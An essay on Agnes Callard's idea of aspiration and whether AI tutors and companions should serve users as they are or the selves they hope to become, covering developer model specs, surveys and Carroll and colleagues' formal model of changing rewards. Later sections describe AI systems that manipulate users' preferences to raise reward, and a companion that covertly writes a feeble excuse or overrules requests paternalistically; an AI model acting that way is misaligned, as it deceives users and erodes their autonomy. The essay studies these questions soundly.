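# Aspiration and serving the self a person is trying to become

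## What aspiration is, and why it is hard to help with

Aspiration, as the philosopher Agnes Callard uses the term, is the work of acquiring a value that a person so far only partly grasps. For example, a student might take a music appreciation class because she hopes to come to love classical music. Callard set out the idea in her 2018 book *Aspiration: The Agency of Becoming*, and philosophers have since argued about whether aspiration needs a theory of its own. People who are trying to change in this way look for help before they can say exactly what they want. Teachers and coaches have always worked with such people, and AI systems that tutor, coach or keep people company now do too.

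*Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration* (Katsafanas, 2019) retells Callard's contrast between the student and a classmate who wants only a good grade. The classmate would be content to get his grade without coming to understand what is good about music. The student wants a good grade too, but she would turn down any way of getting it that did not also bring her closer to appreciating music. Unlike a music lover, she has to make herself listen, promises herself chocolate for holding out a little longer, and daydreams about walking into a concert hall as someone who appreciates what she is about to hear. If asked what she expects to get out of the class, she cannot give an answer that satisfies her.

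The classmate has an ambition: he pursues a goal whose value he already takes himself to understand. He may well work harder than she does. Suppose another student thinks music would help her unwind after work, so she sets out to acquire a taste for it. This is self-cultivation, because she is changing herself for the sake of something she valued before she enrolled, even though she may end up really liking music. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, the fifth chapter of her book, gives the example of a person who joins a gym to be healthy and expects to grow to like exercise. All these students have different reasons for taking the class, but they might sit in the same row and hand in the same essays, so a teacher cannot tell those reasons from their behaviour.

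### A reason with two faces

On the usual view, a person acts rationally when she does something that serves what she already wants or values. The music student does not yet value music in the way she hopes to, so it is unclear what reason she has for sitting through the symphony. If she says that music is worth hearing for its own sake, she claims a greater love of it than she has. If she says that she wants the grade, she gives her classmate's reason instead of her own. Combining the two answers doesn't work either. People often act for two separate reasons, as when someone walks to the shop for milk and for the exercise, but someone who loved music and also wanted a good grade would already have the love of music that the student is still trying to acquire.

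Callard answers that the student acts on one reason with two faces. She calls it a proleptic ("anticipating") reason, one that a person acts on while knowing that she does not yet fully grasp it. In remarks on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2018), Callard described the near face as the slightly embarrassing part: people the student admires are in the class, she thinks others will like her more, and she pictures an enriched life with classical music in it. The student understands these attractions perfectly well, and they bring her to the class. The far face is the worth of the music itself, which only the person she is going to become will see properly. When she mentions it now, her words sound a little hollow because she could not elaborate if asked.

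Many philosophers are internalists about reasons. They hold that a person has reason to do only what she could arrive at by reasoning well from the desires she already has. In *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard (2016) argued that proleptic reasons fail this test, since learning to value something new is not a way of satisfying old values. If she is right, an adviser who reasoned only from the student's present desires, however carefully, would miss the student's reason for coming.

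Her account of what aspiration feels like from the inside turns on what she calls intrinsic conflict, a clash between two ways of valuing that one person cannot fully occupy at once. A music lover who must choose between a concert and dinner with friends has an ordinary conflict, and she can weigh the two evenings on one set of scales. The student has two sets. Heard one way, the slow movement is the heart of the piece; heard the way she has always heard such things, it is long. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a drug addict who craves the drug and rejects the craving, and that addict at least has a settled place to stand while he rejects it. The student has no such place, because she is leaving one outlook and has not arrived in the other. The old outlook may also have something to be said for it. Some people, Callard observes, connect their indifference to music with being unpretentious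 and straightforward, and for them learning to love it would mean a loss. (She also uses intrinsic conflict to explain akrasia, acting against one's own better judgment.)

For a helper, the most important part of Callard's account is that the person's later self sets the standard for what she does now. Suppose the student pinches herself to stay awake at the symphony. Taken alone, pinching is a sign that she doesn't appreciate music. It makes sense as a response to music only because she is on her way to listening without it, so the standards of the later listener, her aspirational self, determine whether it was worth doing. The student imitates this later self without first evaluating and approving of her, and hopes the later self will approve of what she did to get there. Callard contrasts this with Joseph Raz's view that taking up a goal is like making a promise, in which the earlier self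 binds the later one by giving her a reason to keep it. In Callard's account, the earlier self is instead "the borrower of normative authority", and the later self is the lender.

An aspirant's uncertainty about her goal extends to the steps she takes toward it. When she buys a bus pass to get to her music class, Callard says, she does not really know why she is buying it, since she does not really know why she is taking the class. Many vague goals do not have this effect, and people can act on them without relying on a future self. Someone who wants an entertaining evening but has not decided between a party and a film can still sensibly finish her work in the afternoon, because she knows that unfinished work would spoil either.

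Aspirants will get things wrong. In the podcast interview *Agnes Callard on the Theory of Everything* (Conversations with Tyler, 2018), Callard agreed that a character in Elena Ferrante's novel *My Brilliant Friend* was aspiring when she married a man who turned out to be violent. Aspirants learn by imitation, which often fails, though Callard sees no other way to learn. So knowing that someone is aspiring is not enough to tell whether what she is becoming is any good.

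### The dilemma from Strawson

Callard argues for letting a person who does not exist yet set the standard for one who does, which may seem extravagant. Her case rests on a dilemma she adapts from the philosopher Galen Strawson, who argued in 1994 that nobody can be ultimately responsible for what he does, because nobody can make himself the way he is. Applied to values, the dilemma is that a person's new value either follows from the values she already had or does not. If it does, she has only worked out what she was already committed to, and nothing about her is really new. If it does not, it came to her by accident or by outside influence, and the change was not her own doing.

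The dilemma is hard to escape. A young lawyer who values her career might find that the senior partners all go to the opera, and come to value opera as a means to promotion. Her ends have not changed. If she used to hate opera, getting over the hatred looks like a real change, but the discovery about the partners does not explain it, since she could as well have given up on the promotion. If she got over it because she cared about her career more than she disliked opera, her old values decided the matter. If nothing in her old values decided it, the change was in effect a coin toss, and she did not make the self that resulted. Saying that she built the new value out of older materials does not solve the problem, because it leaves open how she came by those materials. The same question returns for every earlier self, back to an infant who is in no position to create anything.

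Callard replies by separating two demands that the dilemma combines. The first is continuity: the earlier and later selves must stand in a relation of "normative dependence", where norms apply to one self because they apply primarily to the other. The second is novelty: the later self must have at least one value that does not depend on the earlier self's values. These demands contradict each other only if the later self has to depend on the earlier one, so both can be met if the dependence runs the other way. The later self's love of music does not derive from anything the student valued before, but the student's efforts depend on the later self because she is the standard by which they succeed or fail.

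The student's present half-grasp of music causes her to buy the ticket and sit through the concert. What she grasps later settles only whether the half-grasp was a good reason to act on, so no cause has to work backwards in time. Callard also considers whether the value of music could guide the student directly, without reference to her later self. She answers that music guides the student indirectly, through pinches and a wish for the teacher's approval, and that one can recognise this as guidance by music only by looking ahead to the full response it is meant to grow into.

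Callard's account is convincing as a description of how people come by some of their values. She contrasts two cases. In the first, taken from the philosopher Jean Hampton, an investment banker who had wanted to be a clown since his teens finally leaves Wall Street for clown school. He needed nerve, but he had very little to learn about what he wanted. In the second, someone happens to find himself in Osaka, eats very well, and over the following years develops his initial interest in food into a passion. Chance explains how the interest began but not the years he spent developing it, and the passion need not have followed from any older commitment. Philosophers often compare the self to a boat that its sailors must rebuild at sea, and Callard points out that the sailors could still turn a rowboat into a warship.

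The step from there to the authority of the later self is less secure. Callard argues that self-creation plainly happens and that only her reversal explains it. Her argument is only as strong as its survey of the alternatives, and Katsafanas, for one, thinks ordinary reasons that shift as the person changes can explain self-creation. A helper can still learn a good deal from Callard without settling this dispute. Even if the later self has no special authority, the person asking for help is acting for something she cannot yet describe, and her present wishes are a poor guide to it.

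### A long apprenticeship and a single leap

Two other philosophers had already asked how anyone can rationally choose to become different. L. A. Paul's 2014 book is about transformative experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that such an experience changes a person epistemically, by teaching her what something is like when she could not have learned it any other way, and personally, by changing her core preferences. Paul's main example is having a first child. A choice based on statistics about other parents might be rational, but according to the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020), Paul thinks it would not be authentic, because the chooser would not be acting on her own understanding of what her life would be like. Paul's solution is that people can choose the experience to discover what it is like and who they will become.

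Edna Ullmann-Margalit (2006), in *Big Decisions*, compared decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized things but fails for the very small and the very large. In small decisions, a person just picks, as from a shelf of identical boxes of corn flakes (Oxford University Press, 2021). Big decisions change the chooser's core, so she has no stable preferences to reason from. In *opting*, a person makes such a decision in full awareness, cannot undo it, and lives afterwards in the shadow of the life she did not choose. Ullmann-Margalit concluded that whoever opts must leap without reasons. In *converting*, a new outlook overtakes her, and in *drifting*, she slides into a new life through inertia or circumstance. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, writes that converts are moved "coercively", which seems too strong for a category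 that includes people changed by love or patriotic devotion.

Callard treats transformation as something a person does over months or years. In Paul and Ullmann-Margalit, according to *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book in The Philosophers' Magazine, deliberation ends in a decision to be changed, and the change then unfolds by itself. The philosopher Ruth Chang's *Transformative Choices* distinguishes cases where something that follows from a choice transforms the chooser from cases where the choice itself does, but in both the change depends on a choice. On Callard's account, prospective parents imagine and fantasise, try to learn what they can, and watch other people's children to get a sense of what parenthood would be like. Thomason, in another review titled *Aspiration*, stresses that the moment when they say "let's go for it" is part of this longer process and does not complete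 it.

Aspiration differs from slow drift because the aspirant is trying to become a certain kind of person. Two acquaintances might have coffee, then dinner, and thirty years later each have a life that neither could have imagined, though neither set out to become that person. Because an aspirant keeps working toward a change, helping her also differs from advising someone on a single large decision. The person making the decision needs the best information anyone can give her beforehand, and then her adviser's work is done. A learner comes back every week wanting slightly different things, partly because of what her helper did the week before.

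### Three people who want help

The music student has hired a tutor. Five weeks in, she is tired and bored by string quartets, and she asks whether they could spend the hour on film scores, which she already enjoys, or on whatever is likely to come up in the exam. She still wants to learn to love classical music.

A father who shouts at his children at bedtime wants to become patient, and he sees a coach. Some evenings he does well. After a bad one, he wants the coach to agree that anybody would have shouted. His case is partly self-cultivation, since he already cares about his children and knows that the shouting frightens them. But he may have only a thin idea of what patience is. He might think it means keeping his voice down, and find out much later that it has more to do with being interested in why a four-year-old needs to put on her own socks. He could also fall into a trap that Callard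 describes in people who aspire to kindness. When such a person has hurt someone, she thinks about how hard she has been working on her empathy, and worry about her own progress gets in the way of seeing the hurt. Callard accepts that, as her theory implies, aspirants are more self-absorbed than they ought to be, which is one reason they still count as aspirants.

The last case is a shy woman who wants to be a better friend to the few people she knows. Most evenings she talks to a companion AI, a chatbot built to behave like a friend, and she has told it about this hope. One day she asks it to help her write a convincing excuse for missing a birthday dinner. If all she lacks is nerve, she already knows what she wants, and the companion can take her goal as she states it. If she does not yet see what friendship requires beyond being pleasant company, her goal is unfinished. The companion is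 also in an awkward position, because talking to it takes up evenings she could spend with her friends.

### Whose wishes count

Callard contrasts the aspirant with a sick person, who does not know how to cure herself but knows that she wants a cure and can leave the rest to a doctor. The aspirant's ignorance extends to the goal itself, and she cannot be sure that she wants it until she has finished. She also cannot leave the missing knowledge to an expert, because she is trying to acquire it herself. Ji finds the same difficulty in the design of AI assistants. Assistance ordinarily serves something definite, such as a task, a preference or a life plan, but in these cases that thing is still taking shape.

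So a helper has to ask whose wishes count. In a note to *Big Decisions*, Ullmann-Margalit tells of a man who put off having children because his friends had all become boring once they had theirs. He eventually had a child, became boring as he had feared, and was happy. His earlier self would have said he chose badly, while his later self says he chose well, and she asks on whose behalf anyone else could judge. Oxford University Press suggests looking for a compromise between the two selves, but it is hard to say on what terms. A helper also can't wait for the later self to judge, since the shy woman's companion has to reply on Friday. The later self may never arrive, and if she does, her approval is weak evidence, because people who have changed tend to judge by their new outlook, and the boring father would presumably have been content with many other outcomes too.

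There are four serious answers. The helper could serve the person as she is now and write the excuse, because her present wishes are the only ones anyone can ask about and it is her life to run. The helper could instead serve the person she is trying to become, and hold the student to her quartets because she will be glad of it once she loves them. A third answer is to support the work of becoming, which would mean helping the father understand what happened at bedtime without excusing or judging him. This is how a teacher might answer, and it is the closest of the four to Callard's own remarks about mentors. The fourth answer, specific to AI systems, is that they should leave it to the shy woman and the people in her life to find out what being a good friend means.

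## The case for serving the person as they are now

Tutors, coaches and others who sell their time mostly follow the rule that the client decides. A music tutor may think film scores are a waste of the hour, but the student pays for that hour and has to live with what she learns. Defenders of serving the current self want helpers, including AI systems, to keep to this rule even with aspirants. They can agree that people change, and that changing may be the best thing a person ever does, but they hold that the person should manage the change herself and that the helper should take instructions from her as she is at each point.

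Their main argument is that only the present person can correct a helper who misjudges what she wants. If the tutor misjudges what the student wants this week, she can tell him, and he can put it right by the next lesson. She can also refuse a plan or sack him. But if he plays another quartet because the music lover she hopes to become would want it, he is acting on a guess about someone who does not exist yet. The student might object, but he has already decided that her objections come from the self she is trying to leave behind, so hardly anything she says could show him that he guessed wrong.

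Callard holds that the later self sets the standard for what the aspirant does now. Those who favour serving the person as they are now can accept this, because a standard for the aspirant's own efforts does not give anyone else the right to enforce it. A chess player who resolves to study endgames has a reason to study them, but her neighbour has no right to hide the novels she reads instead.

A person may also drop an aspiration, and on this view she owes her helper no explanation. On Callard's account, the music student canngive no satisfying answer when someone asks why she enrolled. It would be odd for a helper to accept an incomplete reason for starting and then demand a complete one for stopping. Helpers who did so would make aspirations hard to abandon, and sensible people would stop telling them about their hopes.

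Some aspirations should be given up. Callard treats the social attractions that help bring the music student to class as an ordinary way to start aspiring, but the same attractions also draw people toward aims that never become their own. The shy woman may want to be more sociable because her colleagues treat a quiet evening as a sign that something is wrong. The father may have taken his idea of patience from parenting videos that present every raised voice as doing lasting damage. A helper who holds them to these aims adds to the pressure they were already under. This argument has a limit, since an aim taken from others can still be worth having. The wish to give it up may also come from others, perhaps from friends who sneer at string quartets. Defenders reply that an outsider can seldom tell these cases apart, and that the person concerned should work it out.

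Finally, they object to paternalism. A helper who overrules a competent adult's request for the sake of the better person she might become substitutes its judgment for hers about her own life. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a person's own good never justifies compelling him, although it is a good reason to argue or plead with him. An AI companion that declines to write an excuse does not compel the shy woman, who can write it herself or open another app. The objection to it is therefore weaker than the objection to a law or a locked ward, but the companion still treats her decision about a birthday dinner as open to review. It would be worse for the companion to write a deliberately feeble excuse in the hope that she would give up and go, because she cannot object to something she does not know about.

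A human tutor who holds students to a fixed idea of their better selves makes this mistake with a few dozen people, but an AI assistant could make it with everyone who uses it. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, expect people to turn to assistants when they make long-term plans or choose life goals, and they think assistants could influence "who we want to be and to become". They want people's relationships with assistants to preserve autonomy and to be free of unwarranted emotional entanglement and material dependence. Those who favor serving the current self would welcome the protection of autonomy, but the limit on entanglement is harder for them to accept because a person may want to be entangled.

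### "Teach me, don't tell me"

In the strongest version of the view, a present request can also cover future help. This is a good reply to the obvious complaint that a helper who does as it is told will fail anyone who wants to learn, because it will hand over the answer to anyone who asks. If a learner tells her tutor in September "teach me, don't tell me," a tutor who gives her hints in October is doing what she asked, and needs no theory about a second self to do so. The father could likewise tell an assistant to make him wait ten minutes whenever he wants to write to his daughter in anger.

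Iyer, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Agency*, propose something similar for the design of AI products. Drawing on psychology, they distinguish the long-term preferences people express from the immediate desires they often regret, and they want AI to serve explicit long-term aspirations. They use "aspiration" more loosely than Callard does, to mean something close to ideal preferences, which are the preferences people say they wish they had rather than the ones they now act on. A man who wishes he read more and scrolled less may know perfectly well what is good about reading. Because the aspirations must be explicit, the person who states them keeps the authority.

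The difficulty comes when a new request contradicts a standing instruction. Usually the later instruction replaces the earlier one, as when someone rings a restaurant to change a booking. But some instructions are about how to treat later ones. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him when he begged for release. A learner could tell her tutor to withhold the answers even if she asks for them. If the tutor always follows her latest request, she has no way to bind herself, and her instruction was pointless. If the tutor follows the earlier instruction, her past wishes override her present ones, which is uncomfortably close to what defenders of the current self object to. The best compromise is probably to let her cancel the arrangement on terms she set herself, such as waiting until the next morning.

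Ulysses also knew exactly what he was asking for, as does the learner who wants hints, but the music student cannot yet say what would count as teaching her to love music. "Help me hear what you hear" is a present request, but the tutor can fulfill it only by relying on his own understanding of music. A patient gives a surgeon similar freedom, but she at least is sure that she wants the cure. So this version of the view works well for ambition and self-cultivation. It covers aspiration too, but only by giving the helper wide discretion, and the protection it offers the aspirant is that she can withdraw that discretion.

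### Question six and the curt message

Suppose a learner told her AI tutor in September that she hopes to find out what people see in algebra. At eleven one night, she asks it for the answer to question six. Defenders of serving the current self can accept the tutor first asking whether she wants the answer or just the step she is stuck on. They can also accept it reminding her of what she said in September and offering a hint that would take five minutes. If she still wants the answer, the tutor gives it to her. She may be ill, have understood the other five questions well enough, or have a bus to catch at six. The tutor does not need to find out her reason, because she made her choice after being reminded of her goal.

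This reply is weaker when the request keeps coming. One answer does no harm, but after thirty in a row she may have learned no algebra, even though the tutor only met reasonable requests. Defenders can have the tutor point out the pattern and ask whether she wants to continue. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), researchers gave people a report on their own use of AI for subjective personal questions. The trends surprised participants, and many intended to cut back, though seven of 52 wanted to use AI more and six did not intend to change. One participant had been typing whatever came to mind. The researchers concluded that people often do not use AI in this way intentionally, which counts against treating each request as a considered choice. But the result is compatible with a helper that asks and reminds, because the participants looked at the record and decided for themselves. An intention is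 easy to form while looking at a researcher's report, however, and is weak evidence of what these people did the following month.

Now suppose the father, who has told an assistant that he hopes to become more patient, asks it to draft a curt message to his teenage daughter, who is late home again. His consent covers what the assistant does to him, but not what he does to her. Defenders of the current self can say that the daughter's interests limit what the assistant should write, and would do so equally if he had no hopes about patience. Those interests rule out threats and insults, but not "Home by ten, we'll talk tomorrow", which is curt and may be the best thing he could send. Within those limits, the assistant can ask once whether he wants to send the message now, offer a version that is short without being cold, and then write the one he wants. It should not soften his words without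 telling him, since he would find out from her reply.

Reminders put pressure on people too. Nobody enjoys being reminded during an argument of what he said when he was calmer, and an assistant that did this every time would make each curt message a little more unpleasant for the father to send. So he has to be able to turn the reminders off. He might do that on the first bad evening and never turn them on again. Defenders of serving the current self accept this, though it is the hardest part of their view to accept for anyone who wants the father to succeed.

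Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) would not accept it, because they argue that making AI systems do what people intend is insufficient for safety and that preserving people's long-term agency may be a more robust standard. They are writing about advanced AI in general, but their concern also applies to a man who hands over one difficult conversation after another until he can no longer manage them himself. A defender of the current self might agree that preserving a person's ability to choose is different from choosing for him. But an assistant that tries to protect his agency by refusing to draft the message still overrules him tonight. The two sides disagree about whether he is entitled to accept a loss of ability that builds up one request at a time.

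### What Anthropic and OpenAI instruct

Two large developers have published the rules they want their models to follow, and neither tells its models to just do what the user says. In *Claude's Constitution*, dated January 2026, Anthropic sets out the values and behaviour it intends for its Claude models, and it uses the document to train them. The document says Claude should attend to a person's immediate request, the deeper goal behind it, and any unstated standards the person has. Claude should also respect the person's right to make decisions within their own life, and give weight to their long-term flourishing.

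Much of this fits the policy of asking, reminding and then complying. When a user asks Claude to fix one bug, Anthropic wants it to point out any others it notices, but not necessarily to fix them. If Claude disagrees with how the user wants the bug fixed, it may voice its concerns, but should then try to fix it the user's way. Anthropic also warns Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and considers paternalism and moralising disrespectful.

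Anthropic accepts the kinds of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it. Anthropic makes an exception for people who have said they want to improve their own skills. Saying so is close to saying "teach me, don't tell me", because it changes what counts as help. The passage leaves open what Claude should do when the same user comes back late at night and just wants the code.

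Anthropic makes a second, broader exception for cases where Claude can reasonably infer that engagement or dependence is not in the person's interest, even if the person has said nothing about it. For example, if someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. The phrase "on reflection" also leaves room for Claude to infer what a person wants. A defender of the current self would read it as an instruction to ask the user to reflect. But it could equally permit Claude to guess what she would conclude if she did, and Claude would then be relying on the endorsement of someone who is not quite the current user.

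OpenAI relies more on a chain of command. Its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, states that the company's goals for them can conflict and that models should handle such conflicts by following a defined order of authority. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give the order adopted in September 2025: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody can override the root rules in a conversation. Within those limits, OpenAI is close to the current-self view. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* asks models to help users make their own best decisions and to avoid steering them with an agenda, but also to work to understand their goals and give critical feedback.

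The chain of command would still limit the help that the learner with question six gets. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, from 2024, includes an example in which a developer tells the model to act as a maths tutor for a ninth-grade pupil and to give hints without revealing the solution. A developer's instruction takes precedence over a user's when they conflict, so the pupil who asks for the answer should get another hint, and the model need not form a view about the self she is trying to become. Whether this respects her depends on how she came to use the product. If she picked it because it withholds answers, the model is also following her own earlier request, but if her school picked it, she may never have made such a request.

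OpenAI departs further from the user's wishes in "Respect real-world ties", a section it added to its *Model Spec* at root level in October 2025. The section discourages language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or to emotional reliance on the assistant, even when someone sees the assistant as a kind of companion. Because the section is root-level, the shy woman cannot waive it. OpenAI decided in advance, for all its users, that such reliance is bad for them. The August 18, 2026 update to the *Model Spec* clarified, among other things, which relational interactions are appropriate for teenagers.

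A defender of the current self might prefer OpenAI's method here, even while disliking the rule. The shy woman can read a public rule before she chooses a companion, but Claude's inference about her would be harder to see and contest. Anthropic's approach, however, can adapt to her circumstances in a way a fixed rule cannot. Both companies acknowledge that their models do not always behave as these documents intend, so the documents are evidence of policy, and only testing the models can show how they treat users.

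### What users say they want

If people wanted AI to serve the person they hope to become, that would be a current wish, so anyone who argues for serving people as they are now would have to take it seriously. Two research projects published in 2026 seem to disagree about whether people want this.

Iyer and colleagues ran two studies with a nationally representative sample of Americans who use generative AI. The first examined what people wanted to use AI for and where they felt it had made them more capable. Instrumental uses ranked highest on both measures. Users mostly valued AI for completing tasks, finding information and learning, while social and emotional benefits were less common and less salient. In the second study, people who felt more able to shape a model's output also felt more in control of their experience and reported greater gains in capability. The researchers conclude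 that user agency should be a primary design principle. However, capability might also lead to the feeling of control, since people who are good with these tools probably feel in charge of them and get more out of them.

Personal change appears much more prominent in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. During one week in December 2025, the company invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview conducted by a version of Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. The interviewer asked what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, then asked what that would make possible in their lives. Claude later sorted each person's main hope into a single category. Professional excellence came first at 18.8%. Personal transformation, which covers AI as a guide, coach or support for growth and wellbeing, came second at 13.7%, ahead of life management at 13.5%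 and time freedom at 11.1%.

Personal transformation ranked second in large part because of how Anthropic drew its categories. It beat life management by 0.2 percentage points, or roughly 160 people. Practical hopes are split among professional excellence, life management, time freedom, financial independence and entrepreneurship, which together come to about 62%. Anthropic lists learning separately, at 8.4%, but Iyer and colleagues count it as instrumental, which would bring the instrumental share to about 70%. Personal transformation is also a mixed group. About 24% wanted a partner to think with, 21% support with their mental health, 8% help with their physical health and 5% romantic connection with AI. Someone who wants relief from anxiety usually knows what she wants, so she is not an aspirant in Callard's sense. A respondent in Hungary comes closer, having watched AI model emotional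 intelligence and hoped to become a better person by treating people the same way.

The studies also asked different questions. Anthropic's magic wand question invited people to describe a life, rather than the tasks they would list if asked what AI is useful for. Anthropic found that many people began with productivity but changed their answer when the interviewer asked about the hope behind it, for example from automating emails to spending more time with family. When the interviewer asked what AI had already done for them, productivity was at 32% and emotional support at 6.1%, much closer to the answers Iyer and colleagues got from Americans.

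Differences between the samples would also make the results differ. Anthropic interviewed volunteers from around the world who already used its product, and it asked about their hopes before their worries. In East Asia, 19% of them put personal transformation first, the highest share of any region. Together, the two projects suggest that most people want practical help from AI, and that a sizeable minority also hope it will help them change.

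Wanting help to change is different from wanting a helper that overrules you, and neither project asked people to choose between the two in its main questions. Anthropic's interviewees raised concerns on both sides. About 11.7% worried that AI is too restricted, some of them because of paternalistic filtering, while 10.8% worried that it is too agreeable and 16.3% feared that relying on it would weaken their own thinking.

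One respondent in South Korea talked to Claude more and more while a friendship was under strain, because Claude seemed to understand, and then lost the friend. "I should have talked with that friend, not you," the respondent told the interviewer. Claude presumably did what this person asked in each conversation, but in any of them it could also have asked whether they wanted help writing to the friend.

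## The case for serving the person they are trying to become

Suppose the shy woman's companion writes every excuse she asks for. Each one is her own business, but by the end of the year she has seen her friends four times. Those who want helpers to serve the aspirational self would say the companion served her badly, because she told it she wanted to be a better friend and it helped her go on as before.

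Defenders of this view answer the charge of paternalism by pointing out that the aim is the person's own. The music student, for example, told her tutor when she hired him that she wanted to become someone who loves string quartets. They also argue that giving her the film scores she asks for changes her, because tastes grow with use. After a term of film scores, she may find string quartets even more tedious than she did at the start. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes a similar criticism of personalized AI assistants, which target the preferences they currently infer from a user and so fail to account for changes in the user.

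*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks an AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. In another version, developers have trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction. It has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well, so it supports her bad eating. She ends up content, but the Alice who asked for help would be horrified.

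An aspiration covers more than an instruction, though defenders of the current self would treat Alice's first request as a standing instruction and argue about whether she can cancel it. The shy woman has never mentioned birthday excuses, and she may not yet see that they are related to friendship. A helper who serves her aspirational self has to work out what her aim implies in cases she did not foresee.

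### An advisor with two models of its user

In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (2025), Lang, a philosopher at Oxford, describes how an AI advisor might serve the person its user is trying to become. He starts with an ordinary language model and pairs it with one user. It learns about her from questionnaires and interviews, and perhaps from her search history, purchases or fitness tracker. Lang prefers to combine the two kinds of source, because behavioral data needs interpreting and people's reports about themselves can be dishonest or mistaken. In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (2026), a reply to the philosopher Matthieu Queloz, he adds that the advisor should take in information only from its user, to keep out the values of companies and governments.

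The advisor uses this information to build two models, a "digital duplicate" of the user at present and a projection of her aspirational self. When she asks for advice, it compares the two and gives the answer it predicts is most likely to narrow the gap between them. It can revise both models as it learns more.

In Lang's example, a generous homestay host offers a guest a meat dish, and the guest asks the advisor whether to eat it. If the guest aspires to be a strict vegetarian, narrowing the gap presumably means declining, and the advisor could suggest a way to do so without hurting the host. But if the guest only aspires to be more thoughtful about what they consume, the advisor might reasonably tell them to eat, since a thoughtful person would also consider the host who cooked the meal. The duplicate matters too, because a guest who always gives in when a host looks disappointed needs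 different advice from one who has refused meat many times. The guest might also reply that they no longer want to be a vegetarian, and the advisor would have to tell a change of mind from an excuse, a difficulty Lang calls the Anchoring Problem.

Lang does not think the advisor ever has to choose between its two models, since one describes where the user is and the other where she wants to go. Someone who hopes to lose 20 pounds may not want to do it in a month by any means necessary. Lang would include that wish in the model of her aspirational self, along with her other wishes about how she gets there. The music student could likewise aspire to love quartets without having a miserable autumn.

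He gives three reasons for preferring such an advisor to a generic one built around a fixed creed, such as utilitarianism or Calvinism:

- A person has little reason to pick a generic advisor unless she already accepts its creed, at least in part. A personalized advisor can start from whatever she values.
- Decisions belong to particular people. Someone choosing between philosophy, law and botany will get little from general remarks about the examined life, but an advisor that knows her can remind her of what she has cared about and why.
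- A personalized advisor can change as she does. A generic one preaches the same doctrine on its thousandth day as on its first, and can only try to explain her doubts away.

The first reason is weaker for aspirants than for other people. The student does not share her tutor's strong views about music, but she hired him because she hopes to understand them. People enter apprenticeships and religious orders for similar reasons. Lang allows that partial or tentative agreement might be enough to choose a generic advisor, and aspirants often have that kind of agreement. His third reason is stronger, since even a student who chose her tutor for his convictions may outgrow them.

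A simpler design of this kind already exists in language teaching. *AI Twin* (2026) describes a tool for practicing spoken English that talks to learners as a more fluent and confident version of themselves. Most learners know roughly what fluent English sounds like, so their aim is closer to ambition than to aspiration in Callard's sense. It is harder to model a future self who loves quartets when the user cannot yet say what is good about the music.

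### A future self and an aspirational self

Serving the aspirational self is easily confused with serving whatever self the person will have later. Suppose the tutor decides what the music student will listen to for twelve weeks. She now rates a week of familiar songs at 6 and a week of quartets at 2. The quartet-lover she could become would rate the songs at 5 and the quartets at 8. The tutor could also play her ambient music. Both the student and the quartet-lover would rate it at 1, but twelve weeks of it would turn the student into someone who rates it at 9. Twelve weeks of songs would leave her taste unchanged.

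| Whose taste rates the twelve weeks | Songs | Quartets | Ambient music | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student as she is now | 72 | 24 | 12 | Songs |
| The quartet-lover she hopes to become | 60 | 96 | 12 | Quartets |
| Whoever she has become by the end | 72 | 96 | 108 | Ambient music |

A tutor who wants a student to be as satisfied as possible at the end should play her ambient music, though she never aspired to like it. She would probably thank him, but only because the music had changed her taste. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew discusses the same worry about nudges, which L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein raised.

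Carroll and colleagues' formal framework for such cases begins with the Markov decision process, a standard model of a system that acts over time. It has a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a function *T* giving the probability that an action in one state leads to another state, and a reward function *R* that scores each step. A policy determines which action the system takes, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward.

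Their version, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, adds a set Θ of the person's possible "cognitive states", which include anything that affects how she evaluates what happens, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state θ has its own reward function *R*<sub>θ</sub>, and *T* now includes the probability that an action will move her from one θ to another. A case is "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best under the reward function of every cognitive state she could reach. The student's case is ambiguous because her present taste favors songs and the quartet-lover's favors quartets.

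A designer has to choose which θ scores each week. Using the student's taste at the start, θ<sub>0</sub>, throughout gives the "initial reward" objective, and using her taste at the end, θ<sub>H</sub>, gives "final reward". Serving the quartet-lover is a case of "privileged reward", where one chosen cognitive state θ* scores every week, whether or not the student ever reaches it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either risks influencing people in ways they would not want or is impractically cautious. Their most cautious proposal lets a system act only if every self the person could become would rate the result at least as highly as inaction. If the student would otherwise listen to songs, this rules out even one week of quartets, because her present self would rate the twelve weeks below the 72 it gives to songs alone.

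The ambient music example may apply to real systems. Carroll and colleagues think the standard way of training language models on human feedback resembles final reward, since people judge each response after it has affected them. Recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time instead score each moment by the person's taste at that moment, which Carroll and colleagues call "real-time reward". Suppose the student's taste changes after six weeks of a new kind of music. Over 12 weeks, songs then score 72, while quartets and ambient music score 60 each. Over 24 weeks, songs score 144, quartets 156 and ambient music 168. A system that plans further ahead can therefore score higher by changing her taste, but it scores highest by moving her toward ambient music, which is not the change she wanted.

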